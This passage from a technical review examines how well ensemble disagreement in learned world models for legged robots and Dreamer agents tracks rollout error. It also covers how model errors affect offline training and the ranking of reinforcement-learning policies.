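The disagreement is already too small to account for the error after one step, when the model's input is still the true state, so no error has accumulated. The released model's mean squared error was 174 times what the disagreement implied (95% interval 82 to 255), or a factor of about 13 in the units of the state. If the five heads had made independent errors that averaged zero, their mean would have been off by less than their disagreement. Nearly all of the error must therefore be shared by the heads, except for any part caused by random noise in the robot's motion,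 which disagreement isn't meant to measure.

The heads also have little room to differ because they all use the output of one recurrent trunk, and the ensemble members share 89% of their parameters. When Singh trained five complete models separately, the ratio of error to disagreement at 100 steps was half that of an ensemble with a shared trunk. However, this comparison used only four held-out trajectories, and the separate models had 3.5 times as many parameters in total. With ensembles of equal size, the difference was too small to detect in this test.

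The shortfall then grows along the rollout because, after every step, the released evaluation code averages the five predictions and gives all the heads this average as their next input. Their disagreement at step 80 therefore measures only how much they differ over that one step, not how far the rollout may have drifted by then.

For example, suppose the five heads add 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 degrees of error to the knee angle at each step. After one step, their average is off by 0.10 degrees and their disagreement is 0.014, a ratio of about 7. If all five continue from the average prediction at each step, the error after 100 steps is 10 degrees but the disagreement is still 0.014. If each head continues from its own prediction, their errors after 100 steps range from 8 to 12 degrees, their disagreement is 1.4, and the ratio is again about 7. Separate rollouts stop the ratio from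 growing, but they don't remove the error the heads share.

### How much each repair achieved

Separate rollouts raised the released model's coverage over 100 steps from 4.6% to 33%. The rebuilt ensembles in the last two rows made predictions for episodes they had not trained on.

| Ensemble | Each member continues from | Errors within one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Released model, five heads on one trunk | The average | 4.6% |
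| Released model, five heads on one trunk | Its own prediction | 33% |
| Rebuilt model, five heads on one trunk | Its own prediction | 42% |
| Three separately trained models | Its own prediction | 48% |

Five separately trained models reached 60%, but only on four trajectories. In RWM-U's code for training policies, each imagined robot follows a single head instead of the average used in its evaluation code. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* did not test the training procedure, so its result on propagation applies only to the evaluation code.

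Singh also rescaled the disagreement with a separate multiplier for each horizon, fitted on nine episodes and tested on the tenth. For the released model, this brought one-standard-deviation coverage within ten percentage points of 68% at every horizon. Two standard deviations still covered only 84%, instead of 95%, of errors over 100 steps, because very large errors were more common than in a normal distribution.

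Rescaling worked less reliably for rebuilt models on new episodes. Coverage over 100 steps was 67% when Singh combined results from all test episodes, but only 72 of 180 individual checks met the target. A multiplier also doesn't change the order of predictions at the same horizon, so a prediction with a large shared error and little disagreement still looks safer than others.

### What a penalty weight can absorb

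For a reward penalty, it may not matter that the disagreement is too small. Suppose the designers want to subtract $c$ times the model's error, and the disagreement $u_t$ is always the error $e_t$ divided by a constant $k$. They can set the weight to $\lambda = ck$, since

$$\lambda u_t = ck\,\frac{e_t}{k} = c\,e_t$$

No single weight works if $k$ changes along the rollout. If we take the measured factors of 6.6 and 31 as rough values of $k$ for early and late steps, a weight of $6.6c$ gives the intended penalty early on but only about a fifth of it later, so the policy can exploit the model's mistakes late in the rollout. A weight of $31c$ is right for late steps but makes the early penalty almost five times too large, which can discourage useful movements.

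How serious this is depends on which error the penalty should reflect. Singh interprets MOPO's penalty as an upper bound on the one-step error at each state the policy visits, regardless of the error accumulated on the way there. By that standard, the growing ratio is not a fault of the penalty, and a constant weight could correct the one-step shortfall if the shortfall is similar in all the states the policy visits.

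*MOPO*'s other penalty, based on the noise that the models predict, would not work with RWM-U as released. In the released model, the standard deviation that each head predicts was 1,827 times smaller than the error after one step. Li and colleagues interpret the low values as a sign that the environment has little randomness. The loss function offers a simpler explanation. During training, the code draws a random sample from the predicted distribution and measures its squared distance from the true next state $y$. With a predicted mean $\mu$, a predicted standard deviation $\sigma$ and standard normal noise $\varepsilon$, the expected loss is

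$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu + \sigma\varepsilon - y)^2\big] = (\mu - y)^2 + \sigma^2$$

This loss is smallest at $\sigma = 0$, no matter how noisy the data are. On artificial data with known noise, a head trained with this loss underestimated the noise by a factor of 22.

### Training on rollouts or on single steps

A penalty is less necessary when the model is better. RWM's main idea for improving the model is to train it on its own predictions. The alternative, *teacher forcing*, starts every training prediction from the recorded state. Singh trained both kinds of model on the recording, holding out each of the ten episodes once. The later audit gives the ratio of their errors at four horizons.

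| Steps predicted | Error with teacher forcing, divided by error with rollout training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 24 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.0 |
| 368 | 5.0 |

Teacher forcing gave slightly better predictions one step ahead, but rollout training was better over 368 steps on all ten episodes, so choosing a model by one-step error alone would have meant choosing the worse one for long rollouts. Over two seconds, the joint angles were off by 7.0 degrees with teacher forcing and 3.4 with rollout training. Neither model predicted the robot's position well. Over a distance of 1.5 metres, the position error was 0.84 metres with teacher forcing and 0.51 with rollout training, while assuming that the robot kept its last measured velocity gave an error of 0.45 metres.

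Rollout training seems to help because it makes a model's errors shrink over time instead of growing. Singh started two copies of a model from almost identical internal states, gave them the same actions, and measured how quickly their states moved apart. In models trained one step ahead, the gap grew at a rate of 0.61 per second, or about 3.4-fold over two seconds. In models trained on eight-step rollouts, it shrank to about 0.42 of its original size. This is like lowering the model's Lipschitz constant from above 1 to below 1.

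The released model doesn't fit this explanation. Small differences grow in it at 0.70 per second, yet its errors are low, perhaps because it trained on far more data. Even a model that damps errors can settle on a wrong state.

### What happened to the policies

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* trained no policies, so it could not show how much the wrong scale harms them. For the later audit, Singh built a model of ANYmal D in the MuJoCo physics simulator and used it to test policies trained in various world models. Policy training was short because it ran on a 2017 laptop, and Singh did not test the policies on a real robot.

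In a pilot, a policy trained in the released model fell in 10% of episodes. Policies from three rebuilt models, each with a single network, fell in every episode, although their imagined returns were higher (3.8 to 5.1, against 2.1). The returns may not be directly comparable, because the single networks had no disagreement penalty. But these models were also trained on a recording that contains no falls, and at most 0.2% of their imagined episodes ended in a fall.

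Adding a penalty did not solve the problem. Singh trained a five-headed model on the same recording and trained two policies inside it. One policy stood still and the other fell in every episode.

A penalty weight that works for one model can also fail for another. The heads' disagreement averaged 0.46 when the original authors' walking policy ran inside the released model, but was between 1.08 and 2.04 in models that Singh trained from scratch. In one of these models, the same penalty weight made the penalty outweigh any reward for walking, so the policy trained there learned to end its imagined episodes early, and their length fell from 228 steps to 1. This model had other flaws, including poorly scaled state variables and too little training, so the penalty was probably not the only cause.

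Singh then fine-tuned the released model on MuJoCo data and tested 18 copies saved at different stages. All 18 predicted the robot's motion better than the original at one and eight steps, but policies trained in 13 of them failed to walk. The heads' disagreement while the original authors' policy walked inside each model had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with how well the newly trained policies walked. It was a better guide than eight-step error, which ranked the models partly in reverse order.

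This result may have little to do with prediction error. Policy training penalises disagreement, so walking gets a lower reward in a model whose heads disagree more, even if its predictions are accurate. The fine-tuned copies also came from a single released model, and their disagreement may mostly reflect how far fine-tuning moved them from it.

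## What happens when the rollout runs in a learned latent space?

Unlike RWM-U, a world model that learns from camera images predicts latent codes, whose true values no sensor can measure. Designers still attach ensembles to such models and use the members' disagreement as they would for joint angles. *Biased Dreams* tested this practice and found that the disagreement can stay low while a rollout goes wrong, even if the members share no bias.

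### Predicting with and without an image

Dreamer's world model is a *recurrent state-space model*, or RSSM. At each step, a recurrent network computes a summary of the past from the previous state and action, $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$. The rest of the state, $z_t$, is a random sample that covers what the past leaves open, such as whether a foot has slipped. The model can draw this sample from either of two distributions:

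$$\text{prior: } p(z_t \mid h_t) \qquad\qquad \text{posterior: } q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)$$

The *prior* depends only on the past, while the *posterior* also depends on the current camera image $o_t$. Suppose the walking robot catches its foot on a step. The prior might still describe a robot with its torso at 1.0 metre, because most strides continue that way. The image shows the torso at 0.7 metres, so the posterior describes a stumbling robot, and the next prediction starts from there. *Dream to Control* compares the model to a Kalman filter, a standard tracking method that alternates between predicting and correcting.

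When the agent acts, it receives a new image at every step and can use the posterior. Imagined rollouts have no images, so the agent has to draw every state from the prior, and each sample becomes the input for the next prediction.

Training makes the prior resemble the posterior. Leaving out some weights, the loss is

$$\sum_t \Big[ -\log p(o_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \log p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid h_t)\big) \Big]$$

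The first two terms favor states from which the model can reconstruct the image and the reward. The last term measures how far apart the two distributions are, and it is zero if the image adds nothing to the prior's prediction. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means $\Delta$ apart, it equals $\Delta^2/2\sigma^2$.

During training, the previous sample $z_{t-1}$ always comes from the posterior, so the prior learns to predict one step ahead from states that an image has just corrected. From the second imagined step onwards, it has to predict from its own uncorrected samples, and this loss never trains it on those. This training setup resembles teacher forcing, which gave worse long predictions than rollout training in Singh's tests.

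Long predictions can still look convincing. *Dream to Control* describes its RSSM's open-loop predictions for two unseen videos as accurate, but two examples don't show how often rollouts go wrong or whether an agent would detect the errors.

### Testing 50 steps of imagination

An ensemble for an RSSM usually consists of small networks that each predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. Their disagreement is a *local* measure of uncertainty, covering a single transition from their input state. An agent that relies on a long rollout also needs an estimate of the *trajectory-level* error, which is how far the imagined state is from the state the robot would really be in.

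In state-based models, local disagreement between ensemble members often indicates some of the trajectory-level error, because a rollout that goes wrong tends to end up in strange states, where the members disagree. *Biased Dreams* (Julia Berger, Bernd Frauenknecht, Sebastian Trimpe and Bastian Leibe, *Reinforcement Learning Journal*, 2026) examines whether the same holds for an RSSM. Frauenknecht had earlier led the work that used uncertainty to set rollout lengths in state-based models.

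The team trained Dreamer agents from images on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, running as a cheetah, hopping on one leg and running on two legs. Each task had five training runs of a million environment steps. They tested both kinds of RSSM, one with a normally distributed $z_t$, as in the first Dreamer, and one with categorical variables, as in its successors. Alongside each world model, they trained an ensemble of five networks to predict the next latent state that the world model would infer from a real image. Training the ensemble could not alter the world model.

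After training, they generated 50-step rollouts with the final policy. In an imagined rollout, the model received no images after the start. For comparison, they also generated corrected rollouts, in which the model made each one-step prediction from a state that included the latest real image. For each training run, they chose the ten starting states with the lowest ensemble disagreement as familiar and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar, and ran ten rollouts from each state.

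To compare a latent state with the simulator, the team trained an additional network, a decoder, to recover the robot's posture from the latent state. Dreamer performed about as well with this decoder as without it. The team then replayed each rollout's actions in the simulator from the corresponding starting posture. The state error at each step was the average absolute difference between the predicted and simulated body positions. They measured reward error in the same way, as predicted minus simulated reward, but from 1,000 random starting states per training run.

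Corrected rollouts from familiar states stayed accurate. Those from unfamiliar states began with a large state error, which fell as new images arrived. In imagined rollouts, the state error grew whether the starting state was familiar or unfamiliar.

Disagreement did not grow with the state error. It stayed low and stable throughout rollouts from familiar states. In rollouts from unfamiliar states, it began high but soon fell to the same low level, while the state error kept growing. Predicted rewards were accurate in corrected rollouts but systematically too high in imagined ones. Both kinds of RSSM behaved similarly.

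*Biased Dreams* attributes these results to an *attractor*, a region that draws rollouts towards it. On this account, imagined states drift towards parts of the latent space that are well covered by the model's training data, even if the real robot is doing something else. Once a rollout gets there, the predictions look normal and differ little between ensemble members, and the reward predictor outputs what the agent usually earned in such states.

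### Correct about the next step, wrong about the robot

An ensemble can be right about the next step when the rollout is wrong. Suppose a walking robot recovers from any lean below 3 degrees, with the lean shrinking to 80% of its previous size at each step. Beyond 3 degrees, the lean grows by 10% per step until the robot falls at 10 degrees. The training data contain almost no leans beyond 3 degrees, so the world model predicts recovery from every lean. The five ensemble members agree closely below 3 degrees. Beyond that, their predictions for the next lean are 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100% of the current one.

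The rollout starts from a real lean of 5 degrees.

| Step | Imagined lean (degrees) | Real lean (degrees) | State error | Disagreement about the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 6.1 | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 6.7 | 4.1 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 10.7 (fallen) | 9.9 | 0.01 |

From step 3 onwards, the ensemble members all correctly predict that a robot leaning by 2.6 degrees would recover. But the real robot leans by 6.7 degrees and is about to fall.

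When ensemble members share a bias, they all make the same error about the state they receive. Here they make almost no error about that state, and the rollout is wrong because of earlier steps. The agent can't tell the two cases apart because the prediction is confident in both.

In the earlier bound on compounding error, $\delta_{k+1} \le L\delta_k + e$, disagreement can at best estimate $e$, the new error in one step. It does not measure $\delta_k$, the error carried over from earlier steps. Also, $e$ is the model's error at the *real* state, while the agent can only evaluate the ensemble at the imagined one. At the real lean of 7.3 degrees, the five predictions would range from 4.4 to 7.3 degrees and the disagreement would be 1.0. That disagreement could have warned the agent, but the imagined rollout never reaches that state.

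Adding ensemble members or rescaling their disagreement would not solve this. *Biased Dreams* also suggests that better uncertainty estimates alone will not be enough, and that the latent model may have to change. The paper tentatively attributes the drift to how such models learn their latent space, but it doesn't test this explanation or try a remedy.

How the agent uses the disagreement also matters. If the robot earns 1 point per upright step, the imagined robot collects 50 points in 50 steps and the real one collects 7. Subtracting the disagreement at each step lowers the imagined return only to about 48. A rule like NEUBAY's, which ends the rollout at the first high disagreement, would stop it immediately. But it would not have helped with the familiar starting states in the experiment, where disagreement stayed low throughout.

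An agent could also compare whole value estimates. In *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Filos, Vértes and colleagues treat estimates from rollouts of different lengths as an ensemble and use their differences to measure uncertainty. In the example, suppose the critic has learned from real falls to value a 5-degree lean at 7 points, but values an upright robot at 100. With a discount factor of 0.99, a 15-step rollout from the lean that ends upright gives an estimate of about 100, far above the critic's direct estimate of 7. A critic trained only on the same imagined recoveries would also value the lean at about 100, so the two estimates would agree and the agent would get no warning.

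### How strong is the evidence for an attractor?

The evidence that disagreement fails to track state error is stronger than the evidence for the proposed cause, an attractor. To look for one, the team took the best training run on each task, compressed its latent states to two dimensions, divided this plane into small areas, and drew an arrow in each area to show the typical one-step movement. Rollouts from unfamiliar states joined the main streams of arrows. By contrast, on a similar cheetah task, a state-based ensemble made unstable predictions when started from an unfamiliar state.

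The plots look similar across all four tasks and both kinds of RSSM, but the paper presents them as "observations rather than definitive findings". The normally distributed version has 230 latent coordinates, and states that are far apart in that space can overlap in a two-dimensional plot. The two cheetah models also differ in their inputs, architecture and training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the latent space.

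The choice of starting states would also produce some of the fall in disagreement, even without an attractor. The team picked the unfamiliar states because they had the highest disagreement, and extreme values tend to be followed by less extreme ones. The familiar states provide cleaner evidence because they had the lowest disagreement. The same effect would make it rise, yet it stayed low while the state error grew.

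Decoder errors also contribute to the measured state error. They probably don't explain its growth, because the same decoder gave accurate postures in corrected rollouts from familiar states, though it may be less accurate on imagined codes.

The reward result has a more serious limitation. In imagination, the policy chose each action in response to an imagined posture, but the simulator then replayed those actions as a fixed list. If the imagined hopper tilts to the left and the policy corrects for it, replaying that correction may knock over the simulator's hopper if it was upright. A policy running in the simulator would respond to the actual posture and might keep its balance. The measured difference is therefore how much the model overestimates the reward from a fixed list of actions, which can be much more than it overestimates the reward from the policy. Wissmann and colleagues' cart-pole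 models likewise diverged much further from reality on fixed lists than in closed-loop rollouts.

The rollouts were also longer than those in normal training. Dreamer 3 imagines about 15 steps, so only the early part of the growing error would affect its actor and critic. A 50-step test is more relevant to planners meant to look further ahead. In *ELVIS*, for example, Du, Song and colleagues (2026) present a long-horizon planner that uses a Dreamer-style RSSM, and they warn that compounding error makes deep imagination brittle.

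It is unclear how often the drift would lead to overestimation on other tasks. On these four, the robot can earn reward at most steps, and by the end of training the agent has probably stored many examples of competent running, so familiar states are mostly rewarding ones. If the data came mainly from falls, the same drift should make the predicted rewards too low.

The team also did not retrain any policies with the drift removed, so the experiment doesn't show how much the drift harms performance. Their agents learned online, so new experience could reveal and correct some of the model's errors.

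### Learning from another agent's data

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, examined what happens without that correction. They trained Dreamer 3 on 31 tasks, including robot movement, manipulation and simple video games, with three training runs for each setting. They compared three agents:

- The *Active* agent learned online from the data it collected.
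- The *Passive* agent started with new random weights and learned from the complete dataset that the Active agent had collected by the end of its training.
- The *Tandem* agent also started with new weights, but received exactly the same batches of data as the Active agent, in the same order.

The Passive and Tandem agents generally scored lower than the Active agent, although they learned from the same experience. Their world models also made larger errors during test episodes. In a simple maze, where the agent had to move a ball to a goal, only the Active agent succeeded. Places along the Active agent's route had a median of 650 visits in the dataset, compared with 54.5 for the Passive agent's route and 37 for the Tandem agent's.

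Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to a lack of *self-correction*, their term for how an online agent collects data that correct its model's mistakes by acting on them. A Tandem agent starts with different weights, so its policy learns to exploit different mistakes. The recorded data corrected the Active agent's mistakes but may contain nothing about the Tandem agent's.

One moment in the maze resembles the drift in *Biased Dreams*. The Passive agent's ball was in an unfamiliar area far from the goal, but the image decoded from its latent state faintly showed the ball near the goal. The agent was receiving real images in this test episode, so even the posterior can map an unfamiliar scene to a familiar latent state. This single example doesn't show how common the problem is.

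The team then measured overestimation directly by comparing the critic's value at the start of each test trajectory with the discounted reward the agent went on to receive. The policy reacted to the real environment in these tests, so the comparison avoids the problem with replayed actions. Throughout training, the critics of the Passive and Tandem agents gave high values to trajectories that earned little reward, and their errors were much larger than those of the Active agent's critic. The full results cover seven tasks.

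This measure combines the world model's errors with the critic's, since the critic learned in imagination and by bootstrapping. On Pick-Place, a task in which a robot arm moves an object, even the Active agent's critic was off by more than the true return. Chen and colleagues suggest that comparing predicted rewards with real ones might isolate the imagination error better. The study used no disagreement penalty, so it can't show whether an ensemble would have detected the offline agents' errors.

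To separate the model's effect from the policy's, the researchers gave the Tandem agent a copy of the Active agent's world model at every training step. With sensor readings as input, this almost closed the gap between the two agents on Hopper Hop, but the Tandem agent still did much worse on a four-legged robot. The researchers also trained a new policy inside the Active agent's final, frozen model, and it gained no comparable benefit. A model that has learned to predict one policy's behaviour can evidently still make misleading predictions for another.

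### What more data changed

Chen and colleagues let the Passive agent collect 2,000 steps with its current policy at regular intervals and add them to its data. When these additions came to 10% of the training steps, the agent's scores recovered to roughly the Active agent's level and its model error fell markedly. When they came to only 1%, training became unstable on three tasks, and in some cases the agent did worse than without new data.

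The team also tried collecting data only when necessary. Every 5,000 steps, they ran four test episodes and calculated

$$\text{novelty ratio} = \frac{\text{world model's loss on the test episodes}}{\text{world model's loss on the stored data}}$$

If the ratio exceeded 1.35, the agent collected another 2,000 steps. This worked about as well as the fixed 10% schedule, while adding only 5.67% on average. The amount ranged from nothing on two tasks to 20% on Reacher Hard, where an arm has to reach a small target. The ratio measures the model's error in states the agent really visits, unlike disagreement in an imagined rollout.

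The 5.67% figure doesn't include the test episodes. On the control tasks, an episode lasts 500 steps and each check takes 2,000, as many as the agent collects when a check triggers extra data collection. Over a million training steps, the checks add up to at least 400,000 steps. Chen and colleagues point out that the checks could be less frequent, and that a completely offline measure would be better. For the agents with extra data, they report only scores and model errors, so the claim that the critic's overestimation also fell is an inference.

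Collecting more varied data before offline training can help. In another experiment, the Active agent collected data with a policy whose only reward was ensemble disagreement, which led it to places where the one-step predictions were poor. Passive agents trained on this data generally did better than the Active agent that had collected it, and on some tasks they matched an Active agent that had explored for the task reward. On hard tasks, too much of the data was irrelevant, and a mixture of task reward and disagreement worked better. The best weight for disagreement varied from 0.5 to 0.9 across the three tasks tested.

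Expert data had the opposite effect. The team trained Passive agents on only the later half of the Active agent's experience, when it was already performing well. These agents did even worse and had larger model errors than those trained on the full dataset. Successful runs show little of what happens when something goes wrong, so they can't correct a model that predicts success everywhere.

On Quadruped Run, where a four-legged robot learns to run from camera images, the Passive agent's critic overestimated its values, but this seemed to do less harm than on other tasks. The agent improved faster than the Active agent at first because it could learn from good runs from the beginning. Chen and colleagues suggest that something about the task may have limited the damage, but they don't identify what. Perhaps the critic overrated most states by a similar amount. Such an error would raise both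 an action's estimated return and the critic's prediction, so it would largely cancel out when Dreamer's actor compares the two.

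## When does an inflated estimate lead to choosing the wrong policy?

An error that raises every option by the same amount also cancels when engineers compare whole policies. Suppose three versions of the walking policy are really worth 60, 70 and 80 points. A model that adds 20 points to each predicts 80, 90 and 100, so the engineers still deploy the best one and their regret is zero. If the model instead adds 40, 20 and 5 points, it predicts 100, 90 and 85. The engineers deploy the worst policy, and their regret is 20 points. The average overestimate is nearly the same in both cases, at 20 and 21.7 points.

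A worse policy ranks above a better one when its estimate is inflated more than the better policy's by an amount larger than the real gap between them. Here the worst policy's estimate is inflated by 35 points more than the best policy's, and the real gap is only 20 points.

Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, turn this into an exact formula. Let $g(\pi)$ be the amount per step by which the model overstates the reward and the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the situations that policy $\pi$ really meets. For two policies $\pi$ and $\mu$, the error in the predicted gap is

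$$\big(\hat V^\pi - \hat V^\mu\big) - \big(V^\pi - V^\mu\big) = \frac{g(\pi) - g(\mu)}{1-\gamma}$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, $g$ values of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.05 produce the overestimates of 40, 20 and 5 points. The formula uses only the difference between the two policies, so any error they share cancels.

The errors in two policies' values cancel best when the policies behave alike. Suppose the model's error per step depends only on the posture and lies between 0 and 0.5. Each value could then be up to 50 points too high. But if the two policies share 90% of their visits, Ariq and Ahmad's bound limits the error in the gap between the values to 5 points.

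### Why policies far from the data gain most

In the example, the worst policy was also the most overestimated. This pattern is common. Suppose the model is accurate for familiar postures but predicts a reward of 1 in every unfamiliar posture, where the real robot would earn nothing. Policies that spend 5%, 20%, and 40% of their (discounted) time in unfamiliar postures are then overestimated by 5, 20, and 40 points. Time in unfamiliar postures both lowers a policy's real value and inflates its estimate.

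A model could also underestimate the value of unfamiliar postures, but training a policy in the model steers it towards the postures whose value the model overestimates. Training a policy to imitate recorded behaviour does not push it away from the data in this way.

### Scoring an estimator

Researchers judge value estimates with several measures, each of which captures a different kind of failure. *Absolute error* is the average distance between estimated and real values. *Rank correlation* measures how closely the order of the policies by estimated value matches their order by real value. *Regret@k* is the real value of the best policy in the whole set minus the real value of the best policy among the $k$ with the highest estimates. At $k = 1$ it is ordinary regret. A larger $k$ suits engineers who can test a few policies on the real robot before choosing one.

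The table scores four sets of estimates for the policies worth 60, 70 and 80.

| Estimates | Absolute error | Rank correlation | Regret@1 | Regret@2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 90, 100 | 20 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100, 90, 85 | 21.7 | −1 | 20 | 10 |
| 66, 76, 75 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 10 | 0 |
| 75, 72, 85 | 7.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The estimates in the third row have the smallest absolute error, yet they lead to a worse choice than those in the first row. The last two rows have the same rank correlation, but the best policy ranks first in only one of them.

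With many candidates, the top-ranked policy can be the worst one even when the rank correlation is high. If a model orders a hundred policies perfectly except that it puts the worst one first, the rank correlation is still 0.94, but engineers who relied on the ranking would deploy the worst policy.

The right way to rank policies therefore depends on what the ranking is for. In *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2020) compute a probability distribution for each policy's value, sample possible values from it, and choose the ranking that scores best on the user's chosen measure. Besides regret, they consider *top-k precision*, the share of the actual best $k$ policies that appear among the chosen $k$. They find that ranking policies by a cautious lower bound on their value, a common safety precaution, does not always reduce regret.

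Choosing which policies to test by a lower bound on their value can waste a test. Suppose engineers can test two policies before deployment and believe that A is worth 80 give or take 2, B 79 give or take 2, and C 70 give or take 20. If they choose by lower bound, they will test A and B, and the better of the two will be worth about 81 on average. Testing A and C gives about 84, because C might turn out to be excellent and the engineers can discard it if it is not. If they could not test before deployment, A would be the sensible choice.

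### When the critic's favourite is the worst policy

*Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Paine, Paduraru and colleagues, 2020), an early large study, found the damaging pattern in practice. The researchers trained 256 policies per task from fixed datasets and ran each for 100 episodes in the simulator to measure its real value. The value estimates came from critics trained on recorded transitions, without a world model or imagined rollouts, so the study is evidence about value estimates in general and not about learned dynamics.

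The policies came from three algorithms whose critics all learned by the same rule. Behaviour cloning copies the recorded actions. Critic Regularized Regression (CRR) also copies them, but favours those with high critic values. D4PG looks for the actions with the highest critic values and has no constraint to keep it near the data.

The critics overestimated values on all tasks, most for D4PG, less for CRR and least for behaviour cloning. On tasks where a simulated humanoid with 56 degrees of freedom moves through a corridor or over gaps using its own camera, the D4PG policies looked best by the critics' estimates but performed worst. Since the critics shared a learning rule, the differences in overestimation probably come from how far each algorithm let the policy depart from the recordings.

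*Fitted Q-evaluation* (FQE), which trains a new critic for each finished policy, reduced the overestimation considerably. With FQE, the rank correlation for the two algorithms that stay near the data was above 0.9 on most tasks, and regret@5 was often close to zero. But D4PG policies on the humanoid tasks were still overestimated and hard to rank, which also made any ranking that mixed the three algorithms unreliable.

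### Ranking policies with a world model

In *Autoregressive Dynamics Models for Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, Zhang, Paine and colleagues (2021) asked whether a world model could do better. They ran each policy in a learned model and added up the predicted rewards, without a critic. A standard *feedforward* model predicts all parts of the next state at once and treats their random errors as independent. Their *autoregressive* model predicts one part at a time and feeds each prediction into the next. For example, if the hip angle comes out unusually high, the model can adjust the knee angle to match.

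The table covers five of their nine tasks. Each cell lists results for the feedforward model, the autoregressive model and FQE, in that order. Regret is a fraction of the best policy's value, and absolute error is in points of discounted return, with a maximum of about 200.

| Task | Rank correlation | Regret@5 | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole swingup | 0.83 / 0.91 / 0.69 | 0.02 / 0.00 / 0.03 | 6.8 / 5.3 / 12.6 |
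| Cheetah run | 0.64 / 0.74 / 0.67 | 0.24 / 0.01 / 0.11 | 13.6 / 4.6 / 36.5 |
| Finger turn hard | 0.08 / 0.57 / 0.94 | 0.43 / 0.63 / 0.10 | 36.0 / 22.9 / 10.2 |
| Fish swim | 0.95 / 0.96 / 0.59 | 0.00 / 0.03 / 0.49 | 4.8 / 4.3 / 7.8 |
| Humanoid run | 0.35 / 0.90 / 0.74 | 0.44 / 0.32 / 0.24 | 30.1 / 21.0 / 32.4 |

Across all nine tasks, the autoregressive model had the best median on each of the three measures, while the feedforward model did worse than FQE. So how a model makes its predictions can determine whether its rankings are useful.

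The measures often disagree on individual tasks. On Cheetah run, FQE's absolute error was nearly three times that of the feedforward model, but it ranked the policies about equally well. On Humanoid run, the autoregressive model had a rank correlation of 0.90, yet even the best of the five policies it ranked highest had a value about a third lower than that of the best policy available. On Finger turn hard, the autoregressive model did better than the feedforward model on rank correlation and absolute error but had higher regret, although the regret figures are uncertain by up to about 0.1.

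Zhang and colleagues also trained 96 models on each of four tasks to see whether a model's fit to held-out transitions predicted how accurately it evaluated policies. The models that fitted best generally gave accurate evaluations. Among models with a poorer fit, fit was only a weak predictor of accuracy.

These results come from small networks from several years ago. Ariq and Ahmad repeated the exercise with a five-member ensemble fitted to 500,000 transitions. For each of two tasks, cheetah-run and walker-walk, they collected 45 policies from three algorithms, with three training runs per algorithm and five checkpoints per run. They compared 500-step imagined rollouts with 50 real episodes per policy.

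| | Cheetah-run | Walker-walk |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of policies in the right order | about 98% | about 90% |
| Regret when choosing from 8 candidates | 0.0011 | 0.047 |
| Regret when choosing from 32 candidates | 0.0001 | 0.083 |

(The first row converts the reported rank statistic, Kendall's $\tau$, into a share of pairs.) Choosing from a larger pool of candidates made the outcome worse on walker-walk, as one would expect from the optimizer's curse, but not on cheetah-run. The pools overlapped and all used the same policies and ensemble, so the experiment doesn't show how often a larger pool would make the outcome worse elsewhere.

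Errors shared by two policies partly cancelled when the policies were compared, but the amount of cancellation varied widely between tasks. For pairs of policies from the same training run, Ariq and Ahmad divided the error in the predicted gap by the sum of the two policies' separate errors, so a lower ratio means more cancellation. The ratio was 0.67 on cheetah-run and 0.11 on walker-walk. On walker-walk, the model put 4.4% of same-run pairs in the wrong order, compared with 19.1% of pairs from different random seeds. On cheetah-run, however, errors cancelled slightly less for same-run pairs than for less closely related ones, so how closely two policies are related doesn't reliably indicate how much their errors will cancel.

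Underestimates can also reverse a ranking, and the walker-walk errors included a large one. The best policy had a true value of 171, but the highest estimate for any policy was 136.5, so the model undervalued the best policy by at least 34.5.

Penalising policies for ensemble disagreement made little difference. On walker-walk, choosing by a lower bound reduced regret only from 0.069 to 0.064, and on cheetah-run it raised regret slightly from a negligible level. With or without the penalty, regret was much lower than FQE's, which was 0.13 on walker-walk and 0.19 on cheetah-run.

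A model that ranks finished policies well may still be unsuitable for training them further. Ariq and Ahmad trained ten policies per task for 500 more gradient steps in the frozen model. The policies' real returns fell by an average of 22.4 points on cheetah-run, where they had originally been between 40 and 116, and by 28.5 on walker-walk. Their predicted returns did not rise on average, so model exploitation in the usual sense doesn't explain the drop.

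### Choosing which evaluator to believe

Engineers who build several world models need a way to choose which one to use for evaluating policies. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol for testing methods of making this choice. Its candidate models are altered versions of a simulator rather than trained models, which may fail in uncontrolled ways. One set of 15 candidates simulates Hopper, a one-legged robot, under gravity ranging from about normal to five times normal. Another set varies the amount of random noise in the robot's motion.

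The researchers treat one version as reality and record 3,200 transitions from it. Using only these recordings, a *selector* then picks a candidate to evaluate each of 15 policies. The selector's score is the average absolute error of the resulting values. Because every candidate is a working simulator, the researchers can compute its value for any policy by running it many times.

The obvious selector picks the candidate model whose predicted next states are closest to the recorded ones. This failed badly when the true environment was noisy, because a model that correctly reproduces the noise can score worse than one that always predicts the average outcome. The loss that drove RWM-U's predicted noise towards zero has the same flaw.

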